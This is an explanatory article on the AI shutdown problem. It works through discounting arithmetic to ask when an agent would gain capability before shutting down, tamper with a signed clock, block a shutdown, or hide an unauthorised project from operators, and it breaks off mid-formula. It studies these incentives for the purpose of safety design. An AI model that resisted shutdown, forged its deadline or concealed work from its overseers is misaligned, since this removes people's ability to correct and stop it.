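# Whether an AI facing imminent shutdown would first become more capable: discounting and reward design

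## The question and where it comes from

The shutdown problem is how to ensure that people can switch off an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) even when it could stop them. It arises because a system that keeps running can usually do more towards its goal than one that has stopped. Some researchers propose reversing this incentive by rewarding the AI for shutting down. Reward is a number, and designers build or train the system to make its total over time as large as possible. If the reward for shutting down shrinks with every day of delay, the AI has a reason to shut down soon.

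The AI may still have a reason to wait, because becoming far more capable first might let it secure its reward more reliably, or take control of the clock that sets its deadline and keep earning reward. But becoming more capable takes time, and under such a scheme delay reduces the reward. Whether the AI would wait depends partly on how the gain compares with that loss, and partly on how the designers wrote the reward.

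### The bank account and the space probe

On 5 December 2021 a newcomer to LessWrong, an internet forum long interested in the risks of advanced AI, asked whether agents with a limited horizon are a good rule of thumb for the off-switch problem. (An agent here is a system that chooses its actions to increase its reward.) The newcomer started from the standard disaster story in which a superhuman AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips. That goal has no time limit, it covers the whole world, and no level of certainty counts as enough. The newcomer suggested adding a time limit. In the proposed example, a much stronger descendant of MuZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, would be rewarded for earning as much as possible in a certain bank account for one day, and then for maximising the probability of shutting itself off.

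The newcomer granted that such an agent could do a lot of damage in a day, but hoped the damage would stop short of the end of the world, because the agent earns nothing from what happens next month. The newcomer also argued that resisting shutdown and capability gain, two much-feared strategies, lose most of their appeal over so short a period. Capability gain is a large increase in what the agent can do, through research, more computing power, copies of itself or changes to its own code. The newcomer imagined governments, companies and armies adopting the scheme as a general precaution in experiments with very capable systems.

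One commenter objected that this agent has one objective for a day and a different one afterwards, rather than a limited horizon, and that the most reliable way to stay off might be to kill everyone who could switch it on again. The newcomer answered that the agent has a single objective throughout, a sum of rewards in which money earned after the first day counts for nothing. The sum also contains no reward for staying off, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a restart. An agent with an easily reached off switch might already put its chance of shutting down at 0.9999. With sensible weights, it would value a little more money in the account above raising that chance to 0.99999.

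The reply works only if the agent cannot move its deadline. An agent that earns reward for money until a certain time gets more reward if that time never comes, and the obvious way to prevent it from coming is to tamper with the clock. The newcomer therefore proposed a clock that is very hard to reach. Ten years before the agent starts work, its designers launch a space probe that broadcasts the current time and signs each message with a secret cryptographic key it carries. The agent holds the matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not produce one. Its code accepts only timestamps with a valid signature and rejects absurd values, such as a date after the last star has burnt out.

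To falsify the time, the agent would have to break the signature scheme or catch the probe. After ten years, a fast probe is roughly as far away as Pluto. The newcomer assumed that breaking the signature would take longer than the age of the universe, even for a quantum computer if the designers choose a suitable scheme. Nobody has proved that any such scheme is unbreakable, but the argument requires only that the agent think it better to shut down now than to risk its reward on a long research project that may fail.

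A signature protects the clock's timestamps against forgery, but an agent could still cover its own antenna and receive no new ones. A workable version therefore needs a rule that counts missing messages as time gone by. An agent that can use an easy trick like this has no need to become more capable first, so the probe is interesting as a test case only if its designers have blocked the easy tricks and left the difficult ones.

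The last piece of the proposal is a shutdown reward, which the agent receives for shutting down and which falls as time passes. It was to fall very gradually at first, so that the agent would not drop its work and scramble to switch itself off, and much faster later on, for example from about a month after the start. The gradual start has a drawback, since the agent also loses little reward by waiting. Given this shutdown reward, the newcomer put the question most precisely, asking whether an AI that was "slightly-above-human-level but not yet god-level" would expect that becoming vastly more capable would raise its chance of reaching the probe by enough to make up for the shutdown reward lost on the way. The AI's expectation at that stage is what matters, rather than whether it could actually catch the probe.

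The level of ability in that question is well chosen. An AI far below human level could not carry out the research needed to become more capable, and one far above it might already have the probe within reach. An AI between these levels understands what greater ability would bring, but must give something up to get it.

In the probe case, greater capability could also benefit the agent in two separate ways. It could make the shutdown more certain, but the remaining doubt limits this gain, so an agent already 0.9999 certain of shutdown can gain at most one ten-thousandth of its shutdown reward. Greater capability could also give the agent control of the clock, and that gain has no such limit. An agent that could sign any date it liked would stay in its first day for as long as it wished and keep collecting reward for money. The value of doing so depends on how much the agent can earn and how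 heavily distant earnings count.

### Reward, discounting and the horizon

Most formal models of agents do not count a distant reward in full. They multiply it by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that the reward lies in the future. An agent that receives rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on then acts to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

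With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a reward 30 days away counts for 74 per cent of its full value, a reward 100 days away for 37 per cent, and a reward a year away for less than 3 per cent. A reward of 1 per day for ever has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. In continuous time, the agent uses a discount rate r and multiplies a reward t days away by e^(−rt). A discount factor of 0.99 per day corresponds to a rate of about 1 per cent per day.

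Delay can make the reward for shutting down worth less to an agent in two ways that are easy to confuse. The agent may discount future rewards, and the shutdown reward itself may fall over time. If S(t) is the reward for shutting down on day t, it is worth e^(−rt) · S(t) today to an agent with a daily discount rate of r. Suppose S falls from 100 to 90 over the first 30 days. An agent that does not discount loses 10 by waiting until day 30. An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent per day loses about 33, mostly through discounting. Designers set S directly when they specify the reward, but in a trained system they may have much less control over how the agent weighs the future.

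An agent's horizon is how far ahead rewards still count for it. Later rewards don't count, either because there is a fixed cut-off or because discounting has reduced them to almost nothing. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses a dog to illustrate the closely related idea of a planning horizon. A dog that hears its owner call turns round and runs for a reward some moments away, but it plausibly does nothing for a reward a few months away. People work now for a holiday next year. The bank-account agent is time-bounded with respect to its earnings, because only money that arrives before a fixed time counts. Its shutdown reward extends further, to whatever day the falling curve reaches zero, so its overall horizon is longer than the one day in the proposal's headline.

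People were already discussing short horizons as a safety measure before 2021. LessWrong's reference page *Myopia* describes the extreme version, an agent that considers only immediate rewards and doesn't try to influence what comes later. The page also lists a February 2019 proposal to limit the time span an AI cares about. *Open Problems with Myopia*, from March 2021, warns that even if each agent cares about only a single time step, agents at different steps may act as if they had made a deal with one another.

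A second commenter on the 2021 question considered an agent whose goals match what people want, and argued that shortening its horizon at first makes it worse, because it will wreck much of the future to make the present prosperous. Beyond some point, shortening the horizon further helps, because the agent becomes too short-sighted to do much harm and is easier to control. Where that point lies depends on the agent's abilities, since an extremely capable one could do great damage within hours. Whether a short horizon prevents capability gain likewise depends on how fast the agent can improve, since a one-day horizon rules out a research programme that takes a month but not one that takes an afternoon.

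### Why more capability helps with almost any goal

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal, as people pursue money to buy things. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different purposes would tend to share certain instrumental goals, including improving themselves, protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the version now usually cited, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples include greater intelligence and better technology. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes the worry in terms of computing power,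 which it calls "a nearly universal means to almost anything". An AI with a harmless-looking goal, such as solving a mathematical problem, could therefore pursue it by unsafe means.

The core argument is that a more capable agent can carry out every plan it could before, plus some new ones. The best plan in the larger set is at least as good as the best plan in the smaller one, so added capability never lowers the reward the agent can expect, and usually raises it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it seems to apply to a paperclip maker and a bank-account agent alike.

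The thesis gives an agent a standing reason to become more capable, but it assumes that the agent gives up nothing to do so. If becoming more capable takes time, the agent has to compare its best plan starting today with a better plan starting later, and either can be the better choice. The agent has little to gain by waiting if it can already achieve its goal almost perfectly, or if its horizon is too short to make much use of the new capability. If the reward falls quickly, it also loses a lot with each day of preparation. The project may fail, or may change the agent so that it no longer pursues the same goal. Whether the reason to become more capable outweighs these reasons against depends on the case, and an agent with a falling shutdown reward is about as unfavourable to the thesis as any case yet constructed.

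### Three ways for shutdown to enter the reward

"Imminent shutdown" can mean different things for an agent, depending on how shutdown affects its reward. In the main case here, the agent is rewarded for shutdown, and the reward shrinks with delay. A shutdown-seeking agent is one whose only or main goal is to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs that have shutdown as their only final goal, partly because this avoids some dangerous instrumental goals. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an AI whose primary goal is shutdown and which does useful work as a secondary goal when it can't reach the off switch.

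An agent rewarded for shutting down does not value survival for its own sake, but it might still delay shutdown. Conitzer worries that it could do so to make major changes in the world, so that its plan for shutting down cannot fail, or to prepare backup plans in case it does. It might also accumulate power while it cannot reach the switch, and possibly as a way of reaching it. Rewarded shutdown is therefore the cleanest setting for the question, because it removes the ordinary motive for staying on and leaves only the trade-off between a surer reward later and a larger one now.

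Most of the literature on the shutdown problem deals with a different situation, in which shutdown merely ends the flow of reward. Stuart Russell's slogan for it, which Conitzer quotes from *Human Compatible*, is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine tasked with fetching coffee fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell says this holds for "more or less *any* definite objective", and Conitzer focuses on the "more or less", because the objective of shutting down is an exception.

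Imminent shutdown removes a coffee-fetching agent's motive for self-improvement that would finish too late, and greatly strengthens its motive for self-improvement that would let it block the shutdown in time. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per day, discounts by γ = 0.99 and expects its operators to switch it off after 30 days. Carrying on as normal has a discounted value of about 26. A self-improvement project that takes 40 days is worthless to the agent because the shutdown comes first. A project that takes 10 days, during which it earns nothing, and then lets it block the shutdown and earn 1 per day forever is worth about 90. Without this comparison, it would be easy to attribute restraint to discounting when it comes from the shutdown reward, or vice versa.

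The remaining possibility is a deadline. The agent has a task, must be off by a fixed time, and is penalized if it is still running afterwards. It can benefit from spending the first half of its time becoming more capable if that makes the second half more than twice as productive, or makes shutting down on time sufficiently more likely. Before the deadline, the only drawback of this delay is lost working time, whereas an agent whose shutdown reward falls steadily loses some of that reward from the first hour.

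The bank-account proposal combines all of these. During its first day the agent works against a deadline, although missing it only means losing further earnings. Afterwards it has a shutdown reward that falls. The clock is on a distant probe because the end of the first day cuts off a flow of reward. This gives the agent the same motive to move its deadline that the coffee machine has to disable its switch.

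## The rule for choosing between shutting down now and becoming more capable first

An agent that maximises expected discounted reward has reason to become more capable first if it expects more discounted reward from doing so than from acting at once. How easily this condition is met depends on what the agent would gain from the extra capability.

The derivations below are original, although the arithmetic is standard. They assume an agent that maximises the sum described earlier, discounts at a constant rate and estimates its own chances correctly. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

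### Waiting for a surer shutdown

Take a shutdown-seeking agent that receives a reward S for shutting down and nothing if its attempt fails. For now, suppose it has a single attempt. If it tries today it succeeds with probability p₀, so trying today is worth p₀ · S. If it first spends d days becoming more capable, its chance rises to p₁, but the reward arrives d days later. The agent waits if

e^(−rd) · p₁ · S > p₀ · S, or more simply p₁/p₀ > e^(rd).

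The shutdown reward S appears on both sides and cancels, so making it a thousand times larger does not change this choice.

Suppose 30 days of work would raise the agent's chance of getting the reward from 0.90 to 0.999, a factor of 1.11. Waiting is then better only if the agent's discount rate is below about 0.35 per cent a day. An agent with a rate of 1 per cent a day shuts down at once, because waiting would reduce the reward's value by 26 per cent and improve the chance by only 11 per cent. With the figures from the LessWrong post, 0.9999 and 0.99999, waiting 30 days is better only if the rate is below about 0.11 per cent a year. At that rate, an agent would value a reward a century away at about 90 per cent of its full value.

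No chance of success can exceed 1, so the agent's present chance also limits how long it would wait for complete certainty. The longest acceptable wait is ln(1/p₀)/r. For a discount rate of 1 per cent a day, this gives:

| Chance of success today | Longest wait the agent would accept for certain success |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 461 days |
| 0.1 | 230 days |
| 0.5 | 69 days |
| 0.9 | 10.5 days |
| 0.99 | 1 day |
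| 0.9999 | 14 minutes |

An off switch that the agent can easily reach therefore removes most of this motive to become more capable, even if the agent is fairly patient.

With a falling shutdown reward S(t), the agent waits only if e^(−rd) · p₁ · S(d) exceeds p₀ · S(0). If the reward falls from 100 to 90 over 30 days and the agent does not discount, trying today is worth 0.90 × 100 = 90 and waiting is worth 0.999 × 90 = 89.9. The fall is just enough to make the agent shut down immediately. If the reward fell only to 99, waiting would be worth 98.9 and the agent would wait.

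The probability p₁ must account for the chance that the research fails. Suppose the research has an even chance of working and otherwise leaves the agent where it started, at 0.90. Then p₁ is about 0.95 rather than 0.999, and the highest discount rate at which waiting is better than shutting down now drops by half, to about 0.18 per cent a day.

A penalty for failure has the opposite effect. Suppose designers subtract 1,000 for a failed shutdown attempt, while a successful one still earns 100. With a 0.99 chance of success, trying now is worth 99 − 10 = 89. With a 0.999 chance, it is worth 99.9 − 1 = 98.9. The agent would now wait 30 days to improve its chance from 0.99 to 0.999 at any discount rate below 0.35 per cent a day. Without the penalty, the limit would be 0.03 per cent. The penalty makes the last fraction of a per cent of certainty valuable, which the designers of a shutdown-seeking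 agent should want to avoid.

### Trying again after a failure

An agent with only one attempt has an unusually strong reason to prepare for it. If a failed attempt does no harm, the agent can simply try again at the next step. Let V be the value of trying at every step, as a fraction of the shutdown reward, when each attempt succeeds with probability p. The attempt at this step succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the agent is in the same position one step later, which is worth γV now. So

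V = p + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.99. An agent with a 50 per cent chance per attempt has V = 0.99, since it will probably succeed within a day or two. Spending 30 days becoming more capable, after which shutdown is certain, is worth only 0.74, so this agent doesn't wait. An agent with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has V = 0.50, so it should become more capable first. The two options are equally good when the chance per attempt is about 2.8 per cent. If the agent had only one attempt, it would need a 74 per cent chance of immediate success to justify not waiting.

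Retries also make the possible gain in the newcomer's example very small. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9999 each day and can try again after a failure, raising that probability to 1 would gain it only about a millionth of the shutdown reward, whereas a single day's delay would lose it 1 per cent.

So far the agent has had to choose between attempting shutdown and doing research. If it can do both on the same day, research doesn't delay shutdown, so it might as well do research until an attempt succeeds. Whether it finishes depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. With a 50 per cent chance of shutting down each day, the agent has about one chance in a billion of still running after 30 days. With a 1 per cent chance each day, it has a 74 per cent chance of still running, so it will usually complete the project.

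The formula treats every attempt as an independent draw, but one failure may show that the switch doesn't work at all. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its switch works every time and a 10 per cent chance that its operators have disconnected it. The best plan is to press the switch first and start the 30-day project only if nothing happens. That plan is worth about 0.97, compared with 0.74 for doing the project first. An agent following it would try to become more capable only in the one case in ten where its operators had disconnected the switch. Conitzer's concern about an agent that accumulates power while it cannot reach its off switch applies to these cases.

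If a failed attempt alerts operators and they remove the switch, the agent has only one attempt, so it has a stronger reason to prepare than if it could try again.

### Taking control of the clock

Control of the clock may be worth much more to an agent than the shutdown reward. Let R(0) be the value of shutting down now and R(d) the present value of shutting down after d days. Both figures allow for discounting and for the chance of failure. Let E be the present value of everything the agent would earn if it controlled the clock. The agent spends d days on the attempt and wins control with probability q. If it fails, it shuts down then and collects R(d). The investment pays if

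q · E + (1 − q) · R(d) > R(0), which gives q > (R(0) − R(d))/(E − R(d)).

The numerator is what the agent loses if the attempt fails, and the denominator is the difference between succeeding and failing. If E is no larger than R(0), the attempt is not worthwhile even if success is certain.

Suppose R(0) is 100 and R(d) is 40, so the delay reduces the agent's shutdown reward by 60 per cent. If control of the clock is worth 1,000, trying to gain it has a higher expected reward than shutting down now when the chance of success is above 6.25 per cent. If control is worth only 120, the chance must be above 75 per cent. The next table also varies how much the delay reduces the reward.

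| Present value of shutting down after the attempt, R(d) | Chance needed if control is worth 120 | Chance needed if control is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 0 | 83% | 10% |

The top row resembles the flat start of the newcomer's schedule, when the agent loses almost nothing if an attempt fails, so even a small chance of success justifies trying. A steeper fall in reward helps a great deal at first. But once the reward falls to zero, no steeper fall is possible, and a prize of 1,000 still makes the attempt worthwhile for an agent with a one-in-ten chance of success. A designer who wants to rule out the attempt therefore has to limit the prize too.

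Discounting partly limits the incentive to become more capable first. Suppose control of the clock brings a reward of 1 per day forever, starting on day 30, and R(0) and R(d) stay at 100 and 40. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, control is worth 74, less than the 100 from shutting down now, so the agent never makes the attempt. With a factor of 0.999, control is worth about 970, and the agent needs a 6.5 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt. With 0.9999, control is worth about 9,970, and a 0.6 per cent chance is enough. If the agent does not discount, the total reward from control is infinite, and any chance above zero justifies the attempt.

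Designers could instead cap the total reward the agent can ever collect. A cap of 120 keeps E at or below 120 however patient the agent is, and a cap equal to R(0) removes the motive. The agent must be unable to change the cap even after it becomes more capable, since an agent that can forge timestamps might also be able to change a stored number. Designers could also raise the shutdown reward relative to E. The size of the reward matters here, unlike in the choice about a surer shutdown, because the agent is comparing shutdown with something other than shutdown. But if shutting down now is worth more than any other reward it could collect, the agent has little reason to do its ordinary work before it stops.

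### Blocking a shutdown that brings no reward

The coffee-fetching agent earns a reward of 1 for each step of ordinary work and nothing while it is off. Its operators will switch it off at step T. It can spend the first d steps on a project that earns nothing but has a chance q of letting it block the shutdown for good. The project has to finish by step T. If it fails, the agent goes back to ordinary work until the shutdown.

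The project costs the agent its first d steps of earnings, worth (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). Blocking the shutdown gives it all the earnings from step T onwards, worth γ^T/(1 − γ). It invests if q times that second amount exceeds the first, which means

q > (1 − γ^d)/γ^T.

For a five-step project and a shutdown at step 10, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 invests if its chance of success is above 5.4 per cent. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is only about 0.5 per cent. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives a threshold of 1.17, which no probability can reach, so the agent will not start the project now. The same is true for any γ below about 0.908.

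The agent with γ = 0.9 may not keep refusing. Five steps later, it has five steps left, which is just enough time for the project, and the required chance is now 69 per cent. Valued at the moment of starting, what the agent would give up for the project is the same as before, but the reward it would save is closer. The agent's preferences have not changed, and it could have planned from the beginning to start at step 5. An operator who tested it ten steps before shutdown and found no interest in resisting would therefore have learnt little about how it would behave with five steps left.

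In general, an agent that knows the shutdown date does best to start the project as late as it safely can. At that point, it needs a chance of blocking shutdown above 1/γ^d − 1. This threshold reaches 1 when the project is long enough for discounting to halve the value of a reward, which takes about 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and between six and seven with γ = 0.9. An agent would never start a longer project just to block shutdown, but it might if the project also made its later work more productive.

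A shorter notice period could therefore strengthen the motive or remove it, depending on how long a real capability gain would take. The later section on the costs of becoming more capable covers the evidence on this timing.

### The risk that operators notice

An agent that spends days on an unauthorised project may attract attention. Suppose operators have a constant chance of noticing it each day and switch it off when they do, without giving it any reward. If h is the rate of detection, the chance that the agent gets through d days is e^(−hd). The condition for waiting then becomes

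p₁/p₀ > e^((r + h)d).

The risk of detection, h, enters the formula in the same way as the discount rate, r. A project that raises the chance of shutdown from 0.90 to 0.999 in 30 days is worthwhile only if r + h is below 0.35 per cent a day. Even an agent that does not discount would abandon the project if it faced more than about a 10 per cent risk of detection over the month.

This follows from a general equivalence between discounted problems and problems that end at a random time, which is the starting point of *Death and discounting* (Shwartz, 2001). Both kinds of problem are Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choices made one step at a time under uncertainty. If a process has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each step, its chance of still running after t steps is 0.99^t. An agent that adds up its expected rewards in such a process without discounting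 them makes the same choices as an agent that will run for ever with a discount factor of 0.99. An observer who sees an agent neglect distant rewards therefore can't tell from that alone whether it is impatient or expects somebody to switch it off.

The equivalence has a limit. An agent may discount different parts of its reward at different rates, such as its earnings at one rate and its shutdown reward at another. Shwartz shows that a sum of costs discounted at different rates describes a process about which the agent has only partial information, and does not in general describe one with several time scales. Adding h to r is therefore safe when the agent faces one constant, known risk. If the agent is unsure how closely its operators are watching, each day without a shutdown is evidence that they are not watching closely, so its effective discount rate falls over time.

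The threat of early shutdown does little to deter an agent that earns reward by staying on if it will be shut down soon anyway, because it has little reward left to lose. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 has ten steps left and is considering a five-step project. If failure cost it only the five steps of work, it would need a 5.4 per cent chance of success for the project to be worthwhile. If operators switch it off as soon as the project fails, it also loses the last five steps, and the required chance rises to 10 per cent.

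A forced shutdown that pays the shutdown reward encourages the behaviour it is meant to deter, because it gives a shutdown-seeking agent what it wants. The 30-day project described earlier raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.999. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.5 per cent a day and a constant shutdown reward, the project is worth 0.86 of the reward without monitoring. Trying at once is worth 0.90, so the agent does that instead. If operators have a detection rate of 5 per cent a day, the project's value drops to 0.19 when forced shutdown pays nothing, but rises to 0.93 when it pays the full reward. In the second case the agent starts the project, because operators who catch it will switch it off without fail, while its own single attempt might not work.

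Withholding the reward after a forced shutdown fixes this, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid its operators. The agent is rewarded only if it shuts down voluntarily, so it gains from hiding a project it has already begun. Designers who choose this rule are relying on the possible loss of the reward to deter the agent from starting a project.

### Felling trees and learning skills

Economists have long studied choices with this structure. In *The theory of interest*, Irving Fisher asks when the owner of an acre of growing trees should cut them down. One curve shows how much wood the acre would hold at each date, rising until the trees reach their maximum size. Discount curves each join amounts of wood at different dates that have the same present value. The best time to cut is where the growth curve just touches the highest discount curve it reaches. Fisher notes that this is the only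 point where the wood's percentage growth rate equals the interest rate. The trees gain value faster than money in a bank before that date and more slowly afterwards.

The agent's chance of shutting down can grow in the same way if its research produces gradual improvements rather than one result at the end. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance of success in a single attempt, and research reduces its chance of failure by about 5 per cent a day, so that its chance of success after t days is 1 − 0.5 · e^(−0.05t). The chance of success initially grows by 5 per cent a day, but the growth slows as the chance of failure shrinks. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a day, the agent waits 22 days, then tries with an 83 per cent chance of success. If the shutdown reward also falls by 1 per cent a day, it waits only 11 days and tries with a 71 per cent chance. If the two rates add up to 5 per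 cent a day or more, it tries at once.

A forest owner who follows this rule fells the trees before they reach full size, and the agent likewise stops improving well before it is certain of success. Both results depend on growth that slows down. If each improvement made the next one come faster, the first week of research might not be worth the delay even though a whole month would be well worth it. The agent would then have to compare complete plans, because considering only the gain from one more day could lead it to stop too early.

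A tree grows without using the owner's working hours, whereas a person has to give up earnings to learn. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, models a person who divides each period between earning and adding to a stock of skills, which economists call human capital. The person aims to maximise discounted earnings, after the costs of learning, up to a known end date T. A unit of skill earns a fixed amount a per year and deteriorates at a rate δ, so one more unit acquired at time t is worth

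(a/(r + δ)) · (1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))).

The first factor is what the skill would be worth to someone with an endless career, and the second is the fraction of that value the person has time to collect. If interest and deterioration together come to 5 per cent a year, the fraction is 86 per cent with 40 years left, 39 per cent with ten and 5 per cent with one. The fraction is zero at T, and learning stops.

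In this model people learn most when they are young, mainly because they have longer to collect the returns. They may begin with a period of full-time learning and no earnings, which corresponds to an agent that at first only improves itself. People learn more when the end date is later and less when the interest rate is higher. Deterioration of skills has the same effect as interest, so an agent whose new abilities would soon become obsolete has another reason not to acquire them. Ben-Porath also considers parents who decide on a child's education but count only the years before the child leaves home. They would invest less, even though the child's career is no shorter. Similarly, a long-lived AI system may invest little if the agent making the decision has a short horizon.

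The person in this model cannot postpone T, however, so the model fits an agent that wants to do better work before a fixed deadline and is little help in understanding one that wants to remove the deadline. New capability loses its value to the first kind of agent as the end approaches, but it keeps its value to an agent that could use it to block shutdown, as long as there is still time to acquire it.

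Researchers have used Huntington's disease to test whether people with shorter lives invest less in skills. It is an inherited brain disorder, and the child of one affected parent normally has an even chance of inheriting the mutation. Symptoms typically begin between 30 and 50, and most patients die within one to two decades of the first movement symptoms. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who had started with the same risk of the disease, some of whom turned out to carry the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was around 1.0, meaning that a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy went with about 10 per cent lower college attendance. An earlier working-paper version gave a smaller elasticity,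 0.40, for completing college.

This is a strong comparison because both groups come from families with the disease and started with equal risk. But it can't fully separate the effects of expecting an early death from those of the illness itself. Vazquez, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*, note that cognitive and psychiatric symptoms may appear one to two decades before the movement symptoms. For someone whose movement symptoms start at 35, that could be during college or earlier, so some carriers may leave education because they are already unwell.

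Comparisons between carriers who fall ill early and those who fall ill late are also complicated by the effects of growing up with a sick parent. Vazquez and colleagues studied 14,392 adults who had one parent with the disease. Those whose parent first showed symptoms at 45 or later had 2.35 times the odds of finishing upper-secondary school, compared with those whose parent showed symptoms before 25. This estimate is quite uncertain (95 per cent interval 1.54 to 3.57), partly because the early group had only 187 people. Early onset tends to run in families because a longer form of the mutation brings symptoms on sooner. People who expect to fall ill young are therefore more likely to have grown up with a sick parent, and the disruption at home could explain some of their missing schooling.

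In the same data, people with the usual disease-causing form of the mutation still had 16 per cent lower odds of finishing upper-secondary school than people with a normal gene, after adjustment for the parent's age at onset. In the unadjusted figures, 83 per cent of these carriers finished, against 89 per cent of people with a normal gene. A difference of that size is compatible with Ben-Porath's model, because a person who leaves school at 18 and falls ill between 30 and 50 still has 12 to 32 years to use the qualification.

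## How the shape of discounting changes the choice

With a constant discount rate, a 30-day delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction whether the delay starts today or next year. Other ways of discounting lack this property. An agent that uses one may plan to become more capable before shutting down, but then shut down immediately when the time comes. Or it may plan every day to shut down tomorrow and never do so.

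### Plans that change as time passes

The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + κt), where the constant κ sets how steep the curve is. The value falls quickly over the first few days and slowly after that, which fits some of the choices people make. For example, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) write in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather take $100 right away than wait a day for $110.

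The same reversal can affect the decision to become more capable. Suppose a shutdown-seeking agent with κ = 0.05 per day has a single attempt at shutdown, with a 50 per cent chance of success now or certain success after 30 days of research. Trying now is worth 0.5 of the shutdown reward and waiting is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the agent tries now. But if it considers the same choice 100 days in advance, trying on day 100 is worth 0.083 and doing the research first is worth 0.133, so it plans to do the research. An agent with a constant discount rate of 3 per cent a day would also try at once, but it would have planned to do so all along.

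The hyperbolic agent actually changes its plan, unlike the agent in the previous section that put off its project until five steps before shutdown.

Lattimore and Hutter call a way of discounting time-consistent if the agent's best plan never changes merely because time has passed. They allow an agent to use a different set of weights at each age, and prove that its discounting is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses later are its original weights multiplied by a common factor, which doesn't change which plan is best. Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that if the weight depends only on how far away a reward is, as in the two examples above, only constant-rate discounting is time-consistent.

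For an agent that fails the test, the discount curve alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes several ways to model such an agent. The agent might follow whichever plan looks best at each moment, unaware that it will later abandon that plan. Or it might foresee its changes of mind and plan around them, as people do when they put money where they can't easily spend it.

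### Which agents would rewrite their own discounting

An agent that can edit its own code has a more direct remedy, which is to change how its future self discounts reward. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, a forum post by a self-described outsider to the field, illustrates this with an agent that values a unit of reward at 1 now, 0.1 one step from now and 0.09 two steps from now. The agent will have to choose between 1 unit at the next step and 5 units at the step after. It now values these at 0.1 and 0.45, so it prefers the 5 units. At the next step it will value them at 1 and 0.5, and will take the single unit. Because it can foresee this change in preference, it has a reason to edit its discounting now.

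A constant-rate agent has no such reason, because its future self will rank any two later rewards as it ranks them today. A more patient future self would give up early rewards for later ones that the present agent considers too small to justify the delay, so the edit would only make things worse by the agent's present standards.

By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the hyperbolic agent would do best to keep the discount weight it gives each calendar date today. Those weights fall proportionally more slowly at later dates, so the agent would become more patient over time. With κ = 0.05, a 30-day delay starting today reduces a reward to 40 per cent of its value. The same delay reduces it to 80 per cent if it starts on day 100, and to 93 per cent if it starts after a year. The agent would therefore begin with little interest in long research projects and become more willing to undertake them.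 Designers who want an agent to stay impatient should give it a constant discount rate.

Even then, the stability argument covers only the agent's discounting of its own rewards, so the agent could still build a successor that does not discount. The argument also assumes that the agent can't tamper with its clock. The post's author expects that, by default, the AI would take control of the clock and set it to minus infinity.

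### Short horizons and endless delay

An agent with a cut-off on which rewards count is time-consistent if the cut-off is a set date, such as 1 March, but not if the agent always counts only the next two steps. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such a two-step agent never collects any reward. The agent can collect only once, and the reward grows while it waits: 1/2 if it collects at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step, it would get more by collecting at the next step than by collecting now, so it always waits.

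If these fractions are the chances of a successful shutdown, the agent does a little more research every day, always intending to shut down tomorrow. Its very short horizon would then produce unlimited capability gain. A constant-rate agent with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step, with a 75 per cent chance of success. The two-step agent could avoid endless delay by treating its later selves as opponents in a game. But Lattimore and Hutter find two stable solutions to that game, stopping at odd-numbered steps or stopping at even-numbered steps, and the game itself gives no basis for choosing between them.

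*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation that produced this kind of delay. The agent knew exactly how its small world worked. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six consecutive steps along a longer route. With constant-rate discounting, it took the small reward every time when γ was 0.4 or less, earning 792 over 200 steps. When γ was 0.6 or more, it always took the long route and earned 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two erratically, probably because its planning method was approximate and the options were close in value.

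At one setting of the hyperbolic curve, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward now and begin the long route at the next step. It therefore never began the long route, and it also finished with a total of 792. From the total alone, an observer could not have distinguished it from an agent that gave no weight to the large reward.

Small departures from time consistency do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss from changing its plans is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive times, so rounding errors in a discount factor cause little loss.

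### A shutdown reward that falls slowly and then fast

The schedule in the LessWrong proposal has the opposite shape to a hyperbolic curve. It is flat at first and steep later. It also belongs to the calendar, whereas a hyperbolic curve is always steepest at the present moment, whatever the date. One formula with the right shape is

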